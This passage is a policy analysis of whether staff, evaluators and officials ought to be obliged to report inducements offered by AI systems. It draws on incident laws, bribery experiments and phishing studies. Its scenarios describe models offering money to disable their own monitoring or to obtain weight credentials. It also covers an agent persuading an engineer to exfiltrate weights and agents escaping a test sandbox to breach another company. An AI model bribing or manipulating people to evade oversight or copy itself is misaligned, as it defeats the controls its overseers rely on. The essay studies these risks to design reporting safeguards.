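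Safety and security staff need a slightly different arrangement. They can often help whoever makes an offer most by failing to act, such as by ignoring an alert, and the offer may be most likely to come from a model they are deciding whether to restrict. A member of the security team should be able to report to somebody outside it. Otherwise the person who received an offer might also be the one who decides whether to file the report.

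Outside evaluators, who test models for developers or governments, face a conflict over where to report. Suppose a model under test offers an evaluator help with her career if she leaves out a bad result. If her contract requires her to report the offer only to the developer, the company with the most to lose from the result decides what happens to her report.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two bills that the governor signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The state could plausibly require auditors, as a condition of registration, to report inducements to the registry as well as to the developer. Neither law is known to include such a requirement, and it would not cover evaluators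 who work outside California's audit rules.

Regulators and procurement officials already report to ethics offices, and US procurement officials must report job contacts from bidders. For them, an ethics office could confirm that an offer counts even when software makes it. The duty is harder to apply to legislators. If a campaign group's AI agent promises to support a member's re-election in return for a vote, the promise almost exactly fits the definition of an inducement, yet human campaigners say similar things every day. A chamber would have to exempt lawful political support and concentrate on private benefits such as cash, shares and jobs.

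The software maintainer fits the American test better than some people who hold clearances. In the British incident, approving the AI agent's malicious code could have affected everyone who installed the project. But a volunteer has no employer to report to and no clearance that could be revoked. Companies that depend on the project could pay for someone to receive and investigate maintainers' reports, and could require reports from their own employees who maintain such projects as part of their jobs. Forcing volunteers to report might lead some to quit, leaving even fewer people to notice an attack.

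There is too little evidence to draw many conclusions about infrastructure operators. A large electricity company could copy a laboratory's rule, but a water utility with a dozen employees would need an outside office, perhaps its regulator's, before a duty made sense.

### What AI incident laws require now

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 calculations to train and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

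All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, LawAI, 2026) applies that definition to a real case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

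Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach caused no such harm. The fourth category requires no harm, but an incident must meet all of its conditions. The middle column of this table follows Arnold and Llerena, and the last column applies the same conditions to an invented case in which a model belonging to the engineer's own company offers her $20,000 to switch off its monitoring.

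| Condition | Hugging Face breach | Offer of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring | Arguable, because the agents bypassed restrictions but may not have tried to hide it | Doubtful, because an open offer deceives nobody, though a false promise might count |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and did not plan for an attack on a real company | Met, if the model was doing ordinary work |
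| It shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Hardest to meet, given the limited damage | Uncertain, and perhaps dependent on what the model wanted to do unmonitored |

If the agent ran on a different company's model, the first condition would not be met, because the model would not be deceiving its own developer. The laws now cover stolen models only when someone has been harmed, and Arnold and Llerena want them to apply even when nobody has. As things stand, the engineer could apparently sell her credential, and a thief could copy the weights, without creating a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt.

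They also object that the definition is circular. A company may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or the risk of catastrophe has grown, but that is the information a report should provide. When a report is due, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

EU law has a similar limit. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities. An offer that the engineer refuses would not qualify, because the Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that leads to an outcome such as a death, serious damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

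The American and European duties also both fall on the company that develops or supplies the AI system, which matters more for this subject than their thresholds do. The engineer has no duty under any of them, so she can delete the message without breaking any law. Her employer cannot report an offer it does not know about. The incident laws are written as if companies already have this information, and a duty on individuals would supply it.

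### Changes up to December 2026

Several proposals would widen what companies report, though none would require the person approached by an AI system to report anything. On 18 November, California's governor released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published a few days earlier, lists giving government enough information about serious incidents among the things California still has to do.

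The main bill on this subject in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. One sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting, and that her Republican co-sponsor had not signed on to the changes.

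A state law on AI inducements that required laboratories to run a reporting scheme for staff would look like a new obligation on developers, and the wording of the July version might well block it. A duty on individual employees might survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the bill preserves generally applicable law and rules for those who deploy or use AI, but that courts might read "developer" broadly.

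Even a conventional reporting law can be hard to pass, as Utah's HB 286 shows. The bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. The bill's author plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). As of early December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

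None of this affects a clause in an employment contract, which a laboratory could adopt whatever Congress decides. Nor does it affect people with clearances. SEAD 3 expressly allows agency heads to require additional or more detailed reporting. An agency could use that power to cover offers for sensitive acts as well as offers for information, which would close the directive's biggest gap without new legislation.

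### When the AI system is the insider

Some researchers would apply security rules to AI systems themselves. Apollo Research argues that agencies should treat a model with access to sensitive systems as a possible insider threat, meaning someone who could use authorised access to do harm, knowingly or not. Most US rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models. Apollo Research recommends testing models adversarially in the setting where they will be used, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls to limit the damage if a model gets past both.

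Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust in a way that could harm it, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity" to cover AI systems. They compare insiders by characteristics such as how deliberate and how hidden their actions are, and how far an outsider directs them. The last characteristic would help a reporting office distinguish a hijacked agent from one acting on its own.

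*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) proposes placing counterintelligence officers who specialise in AI inside intelligence agencies. They would track which models had access to which data and recheck each model periodically, much as agencies reinvestigate cleared employees. If a model proved unreliable, they would also identify which intelligence judgements it had influenced, because its developer could repair the model but not those judgements.

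Apollo Research seems to overstate the similarity when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. An agency can copy a model, pause it and test the copy a thousand times, as Graves points out, but it can't do any of that to an employee. A clearance also influences people partly because they fear losing it, and there is little reason to expect a model to respond the same way. Monitoring and access limits carry over to AI systems much better than the threat of punishment does.

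Treating AI systems as insiders would still change what people have to report. SEAD 3 requires covered people to alert their agency when another covered individual is unwilling to follow security rules or misuses government systems. If an agency extended this rule to its AI systems, an analyst would have to report an assistant that kept trying to open files it had no permission to see, even if it never offered her anything. The extended rule would cover some conduct that a duty to disclose inducements misses, but it would not cover messages from an unknown outside AI agent that the agency neither cleared nor deployed. An organisation with its own powerful AI systems therefore has reason to adopt both rules.

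An AI agent can also be the target of an inducement. If a company lets an agent approve code changes, somebody may offer it an inducement to approve a bad one. The company does not need to require the agent to report such offers, because it can record every message the agent receives.

### Privacy, labour law, speech and whistleblowing

SEAD 3 requires agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties when they collect and use reports. It also requires covered people to report colleagues' alcohol abuse, and to report colleagues' apparent mental health problems if these might affect their ability to protect secrets. A duty to disclose AI inducements can be limited to what the sender offered or threatened and what the sender wanted, so it doesn't need to collect such personal information about colleagues.

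Even a short report can reveal private information, though. An agent may have chosen the engineer because it found out about her debts, and may mention them in its message. It may also have written to her private email account, and a duty to forward that message should not give the employer permission to search the rest. The employer should keep the reports away from managers who decide on pay and promotion. In the EU, data protection law would require the employer to have a lawful basis for holding the reports, and would limit what it collects and how long it keeps the data.

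The duty would conflict with labour law mainly over job offers. Mint notes that people who work in AI frequently move between companies. If they had to report every approach from an AI recruiter, their employers would have a list of who might be leaving. The duty should therefore cover a job offer only when the offer is tied to a sensitive act.

Union activity needs an exemption too. US labour law protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay and conditions. If a union's AI assistant tells engineers that they will win better terms by all refusing to work on a rushed release, it ties a benefit to a sensitive act. A careless definition of an inducement would therefore treat the organising campaign as a security incident.

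Free speech limits depend on who imposes the duty and on whom. The US government can require more of its employees, and of people who accept a security clearance, than of the public. A statute that ordered every citizen to report certain messages would compel speech, and courts would want a strong justification. The First Amendment does not restrict a private employer acting on its own, but a state law that ordered employers to collect such reports could be challenged.

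Copying SEAD 3's rule on contact with journalists would be particularly harmful. The rule requires people with clearances to report unofficial contact with journalists who are seeking classified information, even if they disclose none. A laboratory with a similar rule for confidential information would learn which employees had heard from reporters, including reporters investigating its safety record.

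A contact-reporting duty sends information to the employer, which may have a reason to conceal it. Suppose the company's own model offers the engineer an inducement, she reports it, and her managers suppress the report because a product launch is near. She would then need to be able to blow the whistle to someone else.

It is uncertain whether the law would protect her if she did so. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found that no federal whistleblower law was written for AI staff. Courts in 44 states protect employees whose disclosures serve the public interest, but they have required the employee to identify a specific breach of a statute, and ignoring a model's attempted bribe may not breach any. SB 53 has since added protection in California for people who report serious risks. However, late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according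 to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), so an engineer who looks after servers may not be covered.

A badly drafted duty could make her position worse. If the rule required her to report to the security office and discuss the matter with nobody else, she might reasonably believe she could not go to a regulator. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who thought using government channels would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements. They also describe a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI employees alleged that the company made staff get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

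The law should therefore state that employees remain free to contact regulators, law enforcement or a lawyer. Protecting trade secrets is not a good reason to deny them that freedom. As Wilson and colleagues explain, US law already protects whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret to government officials or an attorney, provided they do not give it to competitors or the press.

### A narrow duty or a broad one?

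The best argument for a broad duty is that attackers can choose whom to approach. If only engineers with access to model weights have to report, an AI agent could approach the contractor who repairs the servers or the assistant who manages the release director's calendar. It could also approach everybody, because sending another thousand messages takes little effort. If the duty covered the whole workforce, or the whole public, everyone it approached would have to report the offer.

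This argument is right that the duty should follow the ability to perform a sensitive act, whatever someone's job title or employment status. SEAD 3 covers subcontractors, consultants and grantees, and Wilson and colleagues want to extend whistleblower protection to unpaid advisers and interns. The duty should cover the server contractor, and also the assistant if she can approve anything in her manager's name.

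Extending the duty to people who cannot perform such an act would add much less. A member of the public may receive a hundred fraudulent offers a year, nearly all of them attempts to get money, whether sent by people or programs. A legal duty to report them would mostly produce information about fraud. It would also be nearly unenforceable, since nobody could know who had received an offer and not reported it, and people who had never heard of the rule would be breaking the law.

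Arnold and Llerena argue that laws on company reporting can cover a wide range of events when a report takes little effort, and should save narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Applied to individuals, this principle supports a narrow duty with consequences for those who ignore it, and an easy way for everyone else, including maintainers, small infrastructure operators and the public, to report voluntarily.

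Voluntary reporting would give a poor estimate of how often AI systems make offers, because some maintainers would never learn that they could report them, and the people most tempted by an offer would be the least likely to report it. But a broad duty that most people ignored would have the same defect.

Different rules can impose a narrow duty on the different groups it covers. Laboratories can write the duty into contracts with their staff, executives and contractors, and agencies can use SEAD 3 to apply it to people with security clearances. Ethics rules can cover officials, but for legislators, their chambers would need to act. Evaluators' contracts could include the duty and give them the right to report to someone other than the developer.

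A new statute would add something only after the report has reached the company. A laboratory that learns of a serious AI offer to one of its engineers may have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and competitors whose staff are receiving the same offer would not find out. A state could amend its incident law to require developers to report credible offers for model weights or for weakened safeguards, even if the employee refused and nobody was harmed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might take that power away from states, while Trahan's outline would probably preserve it.

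## Would people report an offer they were tempted to accept?

Whether the engineer reports the $20,000 offer depends on how she has responded to it. If she has refused it, she has nothing to hide, and the duty only has to outweigh the trouble of reporting. If she is undecided, a clear rule may lead her to report it before she does anything wrong. But once she has taken the money, reporting the offer means confessing to something much worse than failing to report it.

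In the hardest case, the AI system has persuaded her, for example, that the model on her servers is suffering and that copying its weights to another server would rescue it. She may then see the $20,000 as funding for a good cause. The payment still meets the definition of an inducement, but she would not recognise it as one. Penalties and amnesties would have little effect on her, because she does not think she has anything to confess. Limits on what she can do alone offer more protection in this case than a duty to report.

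### What silence is worth

We can compare the other three cases using invented numbers. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that her company will catch her if she sells the credential. If it does, she loses the $20,000 and a further $200,000 in earnings, legal bills and reputation. On average, selling is worth 0.95 × $20,000 − 0.05 × $200,000, or $9,000. Refusing and saying nothing is worth zero. Refusing and reporting costs her the equivalent of $1,000 in time and in worry that the security team will wonder why the agent chose her.

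This leaves out her conscience. We can model an undecided engineer as willing to give up $9,000 to avoid betraying her employer, which makes selling and refusing equally attractive to her.

A duty to report could add a $30,000 penalty for keeping quiet, perhaps through a suspension. (Under SEAD 3, the penalty could be the loss of a clearance.) If the company again has a 5% chance of finding out, silence costs her another $1,500 on average, whether or not she took the money.

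| Choice | Willing to sell, no duty | Willing to sell, with duty | Undecided, no duty | Undecided, with duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and stay silent | $9,000 | $7,500 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| Refuse and stay silent | $0 | −$1,500 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| Refuse and report | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

With the duty in place, reporting becomes the undecided engineer's best choice. It is also the best choice for an engineer who would never have sold the credential, because she is now worse off refusing quietly than reporting. The willing engineer still sells, because she was already risking $200,000 and a further $30,000 makes little difference to her.

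The duty's advantage is small even for the engineer who refuses. A company is less likely to discover an offer that came to nothing. If the chance is only 1%, her silence costs $300 on average, which is less than the cost of reporting. The company could raise the penalty, but heavy penalties encourage people to report harmless messages to protect themselves. Making reporting easier would work better. If a simple form and a friendly response cut the cost of a report to $100, even a 1% chance of discovery would be enough to make reporting less costly than silence.

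The duty can deter even the willing engineer, who would never report an offer herself, because her colleagues' reports can raise her chance of being caught. An agent seeking a credential may well write to several people who hold one, and if one of them reports it, the company can check whether anyone else has dealt with the agent. Even without the duty, selling stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes about 9%. If colleagues' reports raised it from 5% to 15%, selling would lose her $13,000 on average.

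Rewards are less promising. With the duty in place and a 5% chance of detection, the willing engineer would need a reward of more than $8,500 to prefer reporting. A company that paid that much would also receive reports of invented offers, which any employee with an AI agent could produce in minutes.

Amnesty matters once she has sold the credential. If an investigation begins and she now puts her chance of getting caught at 30%, she loses $46,000 on average by staying silent. Without an amnesty, confessing means returning the money and taking the full $200,000 loss, so she does better to stay silent however likely discovery becomes. If the company let her off in return for the money and the facts, confessing would cost her only the $1,000 of making a report. But if her chance of getting caught were still 5%, she would rather stay silent and keep the $20,000, so an amnesty works only when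 there is a real risk of discovery.

The amnesty also makes it safer to sell a credential. An engineer who knows about it can take the money, wait to see whether anyone investigates, and confess only if someone does. The company could limit the amnesty to the first day or two, when it can still replace the credential before much harm occurs. Or it could reduce the penalty to, say, $30,000 for anyone who confesses, rather than waive it. At a 30% chance of detection, the engineer would still do better to confess, but she could no longer plan on avoiding the penalty entirely. Although an employer can promise not to dismiss her, it cannot promise that prosecutors won't charge her.

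### Letting one side go free

A well-known proposal about bribery uses immunity to set the payer and the official against each other. Kaushik Basu made it in *Why, for a Class of Bribes...* (2011), when he was chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry. The paper considers harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund or a train ticket. Indian law treated giving and taking a bribe largely alike. Basu wanted to let the payer of a harassment bribe go free, double the official's fine and make the official return the money.

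When both sides are guilty, both want to keep the bribe secret. Under Basu's rule, the payer gains by exposing the official, and might write down the banknotes' serial numbers as evidence. An official who expects this has good reason not to ask for a bribe. The rule works only if both sides know about the payer's immunity beforehand. Basu rejects pardons granted afterwards, because the hope of one encourages corruption.

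Basu acknowledges that officials might face blackmail and false accusations, and that people who bribe officials regularly might stay silent to keep the officials' goodwill. In *The bribing game*, the economist Jean Dreze (2011) objected that Basu had not explained how the legal system would distinguish harassment bribes from other kinds.

Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Letting the briber go free*, an experiment their 2013 working paper describes in detail. In Hyderabad, 360 students played officials and citizens for real money. If the official provided a service without asking for a bribe, each player received 500 rupees, then worth about $10. The official could instead demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees. The citizen could refuse and be left with 50 rupees, pay quietly, or pay and report the demand. The authorities had a 5% chance of catching the official if the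 citizen paid quietly, and a 40% chance if the citizen reported the demand.

When the rules punished both players, citizens chose to pay and report in 25% of their decisions. When the rules punished only the official and returned the bribe, they did so in 59%. The share of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 38% to 24%. The evidence for this drop is weaker, because only 45 people played the official under each set of rules, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

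In a third version, an official who was reported but not convicted could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen. The official gained nothing by doing this, yet 44% chose to do it. Citizens reported less often than they had without the threat of retaliation, and the share of officials demanding bribes returned to 38%.

In the last version, officials could still retaliate, and removing citizens' refunds made no significant further difference to reporting. Abbink and colleagues conclude that citizens reported mainly because they wanted to, not for the money. Citizens were more likely to report large demands than small ones, even when the rules made reporting costly.

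Unlike these citizens, who faced a demand and lost money by paying it, the engineer would gain from the agent's offer and would want to keep it secret as much as the agent did. Abbink and colleagues cite another experiment in which citizens paid officials for favours, as the agent would pay her. In that experiment, punishing the two sides unequally led to more corrupt exchanges. Basu would not give full immunity to people who buy favours, and thinks the heavier punishment should fall on the official, who is the gatekeeper. The engineer is the gatekeeper in the AI case, so an amnesty for her would spare the side that Basu thinks should be punished more heavily.

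It would also be hard to punish the side making the offer instead, because nobody can fine or jail an AI system. A court can punish the system's principal if it has one and investigators can find them. If the system acts for nobody, somebody may still be able to shut it down. A system that expected a report to lead to this might be more careful about whom it approached, but that is speculation.

The finding on retaliation is probably more relevant to the engineer. If she spent two days discussing the offer before reporting it, the agent would have a record of her hesitation and could publish it. Her employer could also harm her, for example by taking her off the servers as a precaution. She may also stay quiet because she fears that a report will leak. The company should promise not to hold her hesitation against her if she reports before doing what the agent asked. The agent would then have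 much less to threaten her with.

### Do employees keep reporting?

There appears to be no published figure for how often people comply with existing contact-reporting rules. The yearly count of reports from US contractors excludes approaches that people did not report.

Research on phishing provides a rough substitute. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. A company can test its staff by sending them fake phishing emails and measuring what share they report.

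*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment in which 14,733 employees of a single company had a button for reporting suspicious emails and each received eight fake phishing emails. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout. Those who were told they had caught a malicious email reported more than the others, but the comparison is imperfect because the others included people who had only reported legitimate emails.

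Employees still reported only about 9% of the fake emails, and even those who used computers for varied office work every day reported only 22%. Among employees who entered a password or did something similarly risky and weren't told it was a test, only 6% reported the email immediately. This group is the nearest equivalent to an engineer who has already accepted an offer, although she would know she had made a mistake and many of them probably didn't.

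*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of records, from 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees reported 5.6% of the emails. Those who had reported one fake email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. Reporting may become a habit, or conscientious people may tend to report both emails. Either way, the results suggest that a security office could receive regular reports from the same few people and hear nothing from an engineer who was considering an offer.

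Training has produced mixed results. In the 15-month experiment, half the employees saw a training page after falling for a fake email, but did not have to read it. They went on to take 2,730 risky actions, compared with 2,155 by the other half. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack.

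A shorter experiment suggests that reminders are the useful part of training. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails to each of 4,554 employees. Among employees who fell for at least one, 7.9% of those who received no response fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw a training page and 1.5% of those who only received a warning email, copied to their manager. Almost none of the employees interviewed had read the training material, and many said the reminder to pay attention was what helped.

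*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable to training. It reports that continuous exercises with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. But *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, found little benefit in a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. heise online's report on the trial is titled *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. The trial deserves more weight because it compared employees under different conditions over the same eight months, whereas a fall in susceptibility over time can have other causes.

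An annual course on AI inducements would therefore probably achieve little. A company could instead remind people when they perform sensitive acts. For example, the tool that engineers use to approve a release might include a question about whether anyone had offered them a benefit or made a threat in connection with the decision. An undecided engineer would see the question before approving the release, and one who had accepted a bribe would have to lie to continue, which some people find harder than saying nothing.

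Small rewards did not increase reporting either. Lain, Jost and colleagues promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a fake email, but they reported no more than the others. One said in an interview that people shouldn't need a reward for doing the right thing. This fits the experiment in Hyderabad, where withdrawing the refund made no clear difference.

All these studies measure attention and effort more than temptation. Someone who notices a phishing email gains nothing by hiding it, whereas the engineer could gain $20,000. But she is much less likely to overlook a personal offer of that size than a routine email about her password. We can't tell from the phishing figures which difference matters more.

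### Testing people with fake offers

A company could test this by sending its staff fake offers from an AI agent and counting how many they reported. It would also learn how quickly reports arrived and which teams sent none.

Such tests could also deter people. In the earlier example, suppose the engineer knows that one offer in ten is fake, and that the company will punish her as severely for accepting a fake offer as a real one. Her chance of getting caught rises from 5% to 14.5%, and she would now lose $11,900 on average by selling the credential, even without a duty to report.

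That calculation depends on a harsh policy, in which the company is willing to end someone's career over a crime it invented and offered to her. If accepting a fake offer cost her only $50,000, perhaps through lost access and a delayed promotion, selling would still be worth $3,100 on average. A gentler policy would protect trust but lose most of the deterrent effect on someone willing to sell.

Even fake phishing emails can cause trouble. During the 15-month study, the company cancelled a planned simulation of "CEO fraud", in which an attacker poses as the chief executive, because it had confused staff. The employees Lain, Jost and colleagues interviewed mostly approved of phishing tests, but only 25 of about 200 invited people took part, and their company had run such tests for years. Earlier studies had found that the tests strained relations between staff and managers.

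Fake bribes would probably cause more resentment than fake phishing emails, because accepting a bribe suggests that someone is dishonest, not just busy or careless. The test might also tempt someone with serious debts who would never have received a real offer. And staff could accept a real bribe because they assume it is a test. Some of the employees interviewed believed that nearly all the phishing emails they received at work were tests, which they could fail without much consequence.

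Lain, Jost and colleagues suggest replacing surprise phishing tests with announced drills, in which the email identifies itself as a test and asks the recipient to report it. Companies could run similar drills with offers from AI systems. A drill would show whether staff could find the reporting form and whether anybody responded to their reports, without testing anyone's honesty, but it would not show what people do when they are tempted.

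To learn whether people would report an offer that tempted them, a company would need to send staff a few fake offers without announcing when. It should tell staff in advance that it will send some during the year, avoid using anyone's debts or illness as bait, and report results only for groups. It should not dismiss anyone for accepting a fake offer, though it might reasonably review that person's access, and it should explain this policy beforehand.

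The company could also use these offers to test whether the duty affects reporting. It could introduce the duty in a randomly chosen half of its teams and send the same fake offers to every team before extending the duty to the rest. If both halves reported at about the same rate, the duty would have made little difference.

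## How could a reporting office handle the volume of reports?

Someone has to read the reports employees send. Improper offers are probably very rare among the many messages AI systems write to people at work, so even if employees mistakenly report only a small share of the harmless ones, those reports could make the real offers hard to find.

Suppose a duty to disclose covers 5,000 people at a company, and each has 200 exchanges a day with AI systems, where an exchange is a message and its reply. That makes one million exchanges a day. If one exchange in ten million contains an improper inducement, somebody at the company receives one about every ten working days. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate of such offers.

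Under a loosely worded rule, people might report 80% of the real offers and one harmless exchange in 10,000. Each person would send a mistaken report only once every 50 working days, but the office would receive 100 of them a day. Reviewing each day's mistaken reports at half an hour each would take 50 hours, or the full-time work of about six people.

A stricter rule might cut false reports to one per million exchanges. People would also leave out some real offers that they were unsure about, so suppose that they report only 50% of those. Over a year of 250 working days, the two rules compare like this:

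| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real offers received | 25 | 25 |
| Real offers reported | 20 | 12.5 |
| False reports | 25,000 | 250 |
| Share of reports that are real | About 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 21 |
| Hours of review | About 12,500 | About 130 |

The strict rule loses seven or eight real reports a year and saves about 12,400 hours of work. Each extra real report under the loose rule therefore takes about 1,650 hours of work, most of a working year for one person. A company that guards valuable model weights might think the work worthwhile, since its losses from one accepted offer could far exceed the cost of that work.

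However, the extra reports help only if reviewers recognise the real ones. Someone who reads 1,250 reports for each real one will probably start to skim. The office would catch ten offers a year under the loose rule if reviewers recognised half of the real reports, and about eleven under the strict rule if they recognised 90%.

### What happened when banks had to report suspicions

The largest precedent is in banking. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if, for example, it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transaction to evade reporting rules. Casinos, money transfer companies and several other kinds of business have similar duties. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

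FinCEN (2026) counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. Butler (2026) writes in *More SARs, not better ones* that the usual trend figures leave out follow-up and corrected reports, which add about 20%. Leaving these out would roughly account for the gap.

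The totals reflect banks' reporting habits as well as the amount of crime. Butler notes that the largest institutions file more than 500 reports a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week, so a policy change at a few large banks can change the national total. Similarly, a jump in reports from one team at the engineer's company might only mean that a new manager had told everyone to report more.

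It is harder to find out how many of the reports are useful. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that tracked follow-up by law enforcement, the median rate was 4% of reports. This figure probably understates how often the reports are used, because investigators can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

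FinCEN's own figures are more favourable. Investigators and other authorised users searched its data 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. At the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, 88.6% of newly opened cases had at least one bank filing connected with the main subject, but only 11.7% of investigations began with such a filing. So a filing usually adds to a case that investigators would have opened anyway.

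Neither set of figures shows how much difference a typical report makes. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has asked the Justice Department to find a way to produce government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations. An office that receives reports of AI offers could avoid this problem by recording the outcome of each report from the first day.

In October 2025, the US authorities tried to reduce the burden. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, confirmed that a bank need not report a transaction merely because it is close to $10,000, the level above which cash transactions require a separate automatic report. Banks also don't have to document a decision not to report, or review a customer again after a report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued.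 FinCEN suggested these reviews in 2000, and people gradually came to treat the suggestion as a requirement.

A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would let financial institutions concentrate on higher-risk activity. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it. FinCEN also accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). But the proposal does not cover changes to suspicious activity reports, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

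These changes reduce the paperwork around reports more than the incentive to file them. Jim Richards, who used to run Wells Fargo's programme against money laundering, told Butler, "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much." Banks get into trouble for missing or late reports. This leads to defensive reporting, where banks report harmless events to avoid being punished for failing to report. The engineer would have the same incentive if her company suspended people for failing to report offers but never penalised false alarms.

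### Why a heavier penalty can make reports less useful

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2011) uses a formal model of defensive reporting, which he calls "crying wolf", to show how more reports can carry less information. He sets out the steps in an early draft (Takáts, 2006), and they are easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. It can check each transfer for $10. The check finds a warning sign in 80 of the 100 criminal transfers and 180 of the 900 honest ones. Filing a report costs $20. The authorities see whether the bank reported a transfer, but not how suspicious the bank found it. They investigate reported transfers more thoroughly, and uncover only 5% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report. They fine the bank for each unreported case they uncover, but never for reporting an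 honest transfer.

Of the 740 transfers with no warning sign, 20 are criminal, so the chance that any one of them is criminal is 2.7%. The authorities find out about 5% of criminal transfers, so the chance that a transfer is criminal and they find out is about 0.135%. If the fine is $10,000, silence costs the bank $13.50 on average, which is less than the $20 cost of a report, so the bank stays silent. If the fine is $20,000, silence costs $27 on average, so the bank does better to report the transfer even though it thinks the transfer is almost certainly honest.

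| Fine | What the bank does | Reported transfers that are criminal |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Saves money by not checking, and reports nothing | None reported |
| $10,000 | Reports the 260 transfers with a warning sign | 80 of 260 (31%) |
| $20,000 | Reports all 1,000 transfers | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

With the highest fine, the reports don't help the authorities choose what to investigate, because 10% of the reported transfers are criminal, the same share as among all transfers. The authorities know no more than they did when the bank reported nothing, and the bank has paid for 1,000 checks and 1,000 reports.

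Takáts proposes lower fines and a "safe harbor" in which supervisors promise not to fine a bank with a good reporting record for some period. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, since each one makes all the others a little less informative. The authorities could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so the fee would change behaviour without making banks poorer on average.

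A less intuitive result is that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The authorities will investigate a more harmful crime more thoroughly, so they are more likely to discover an unreported case, and a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive to report. On this reasoning, a company worried about the theft of its model weights should put its effort into investigation and set a moderate penalty for failing to report, rather than a very heavy one.

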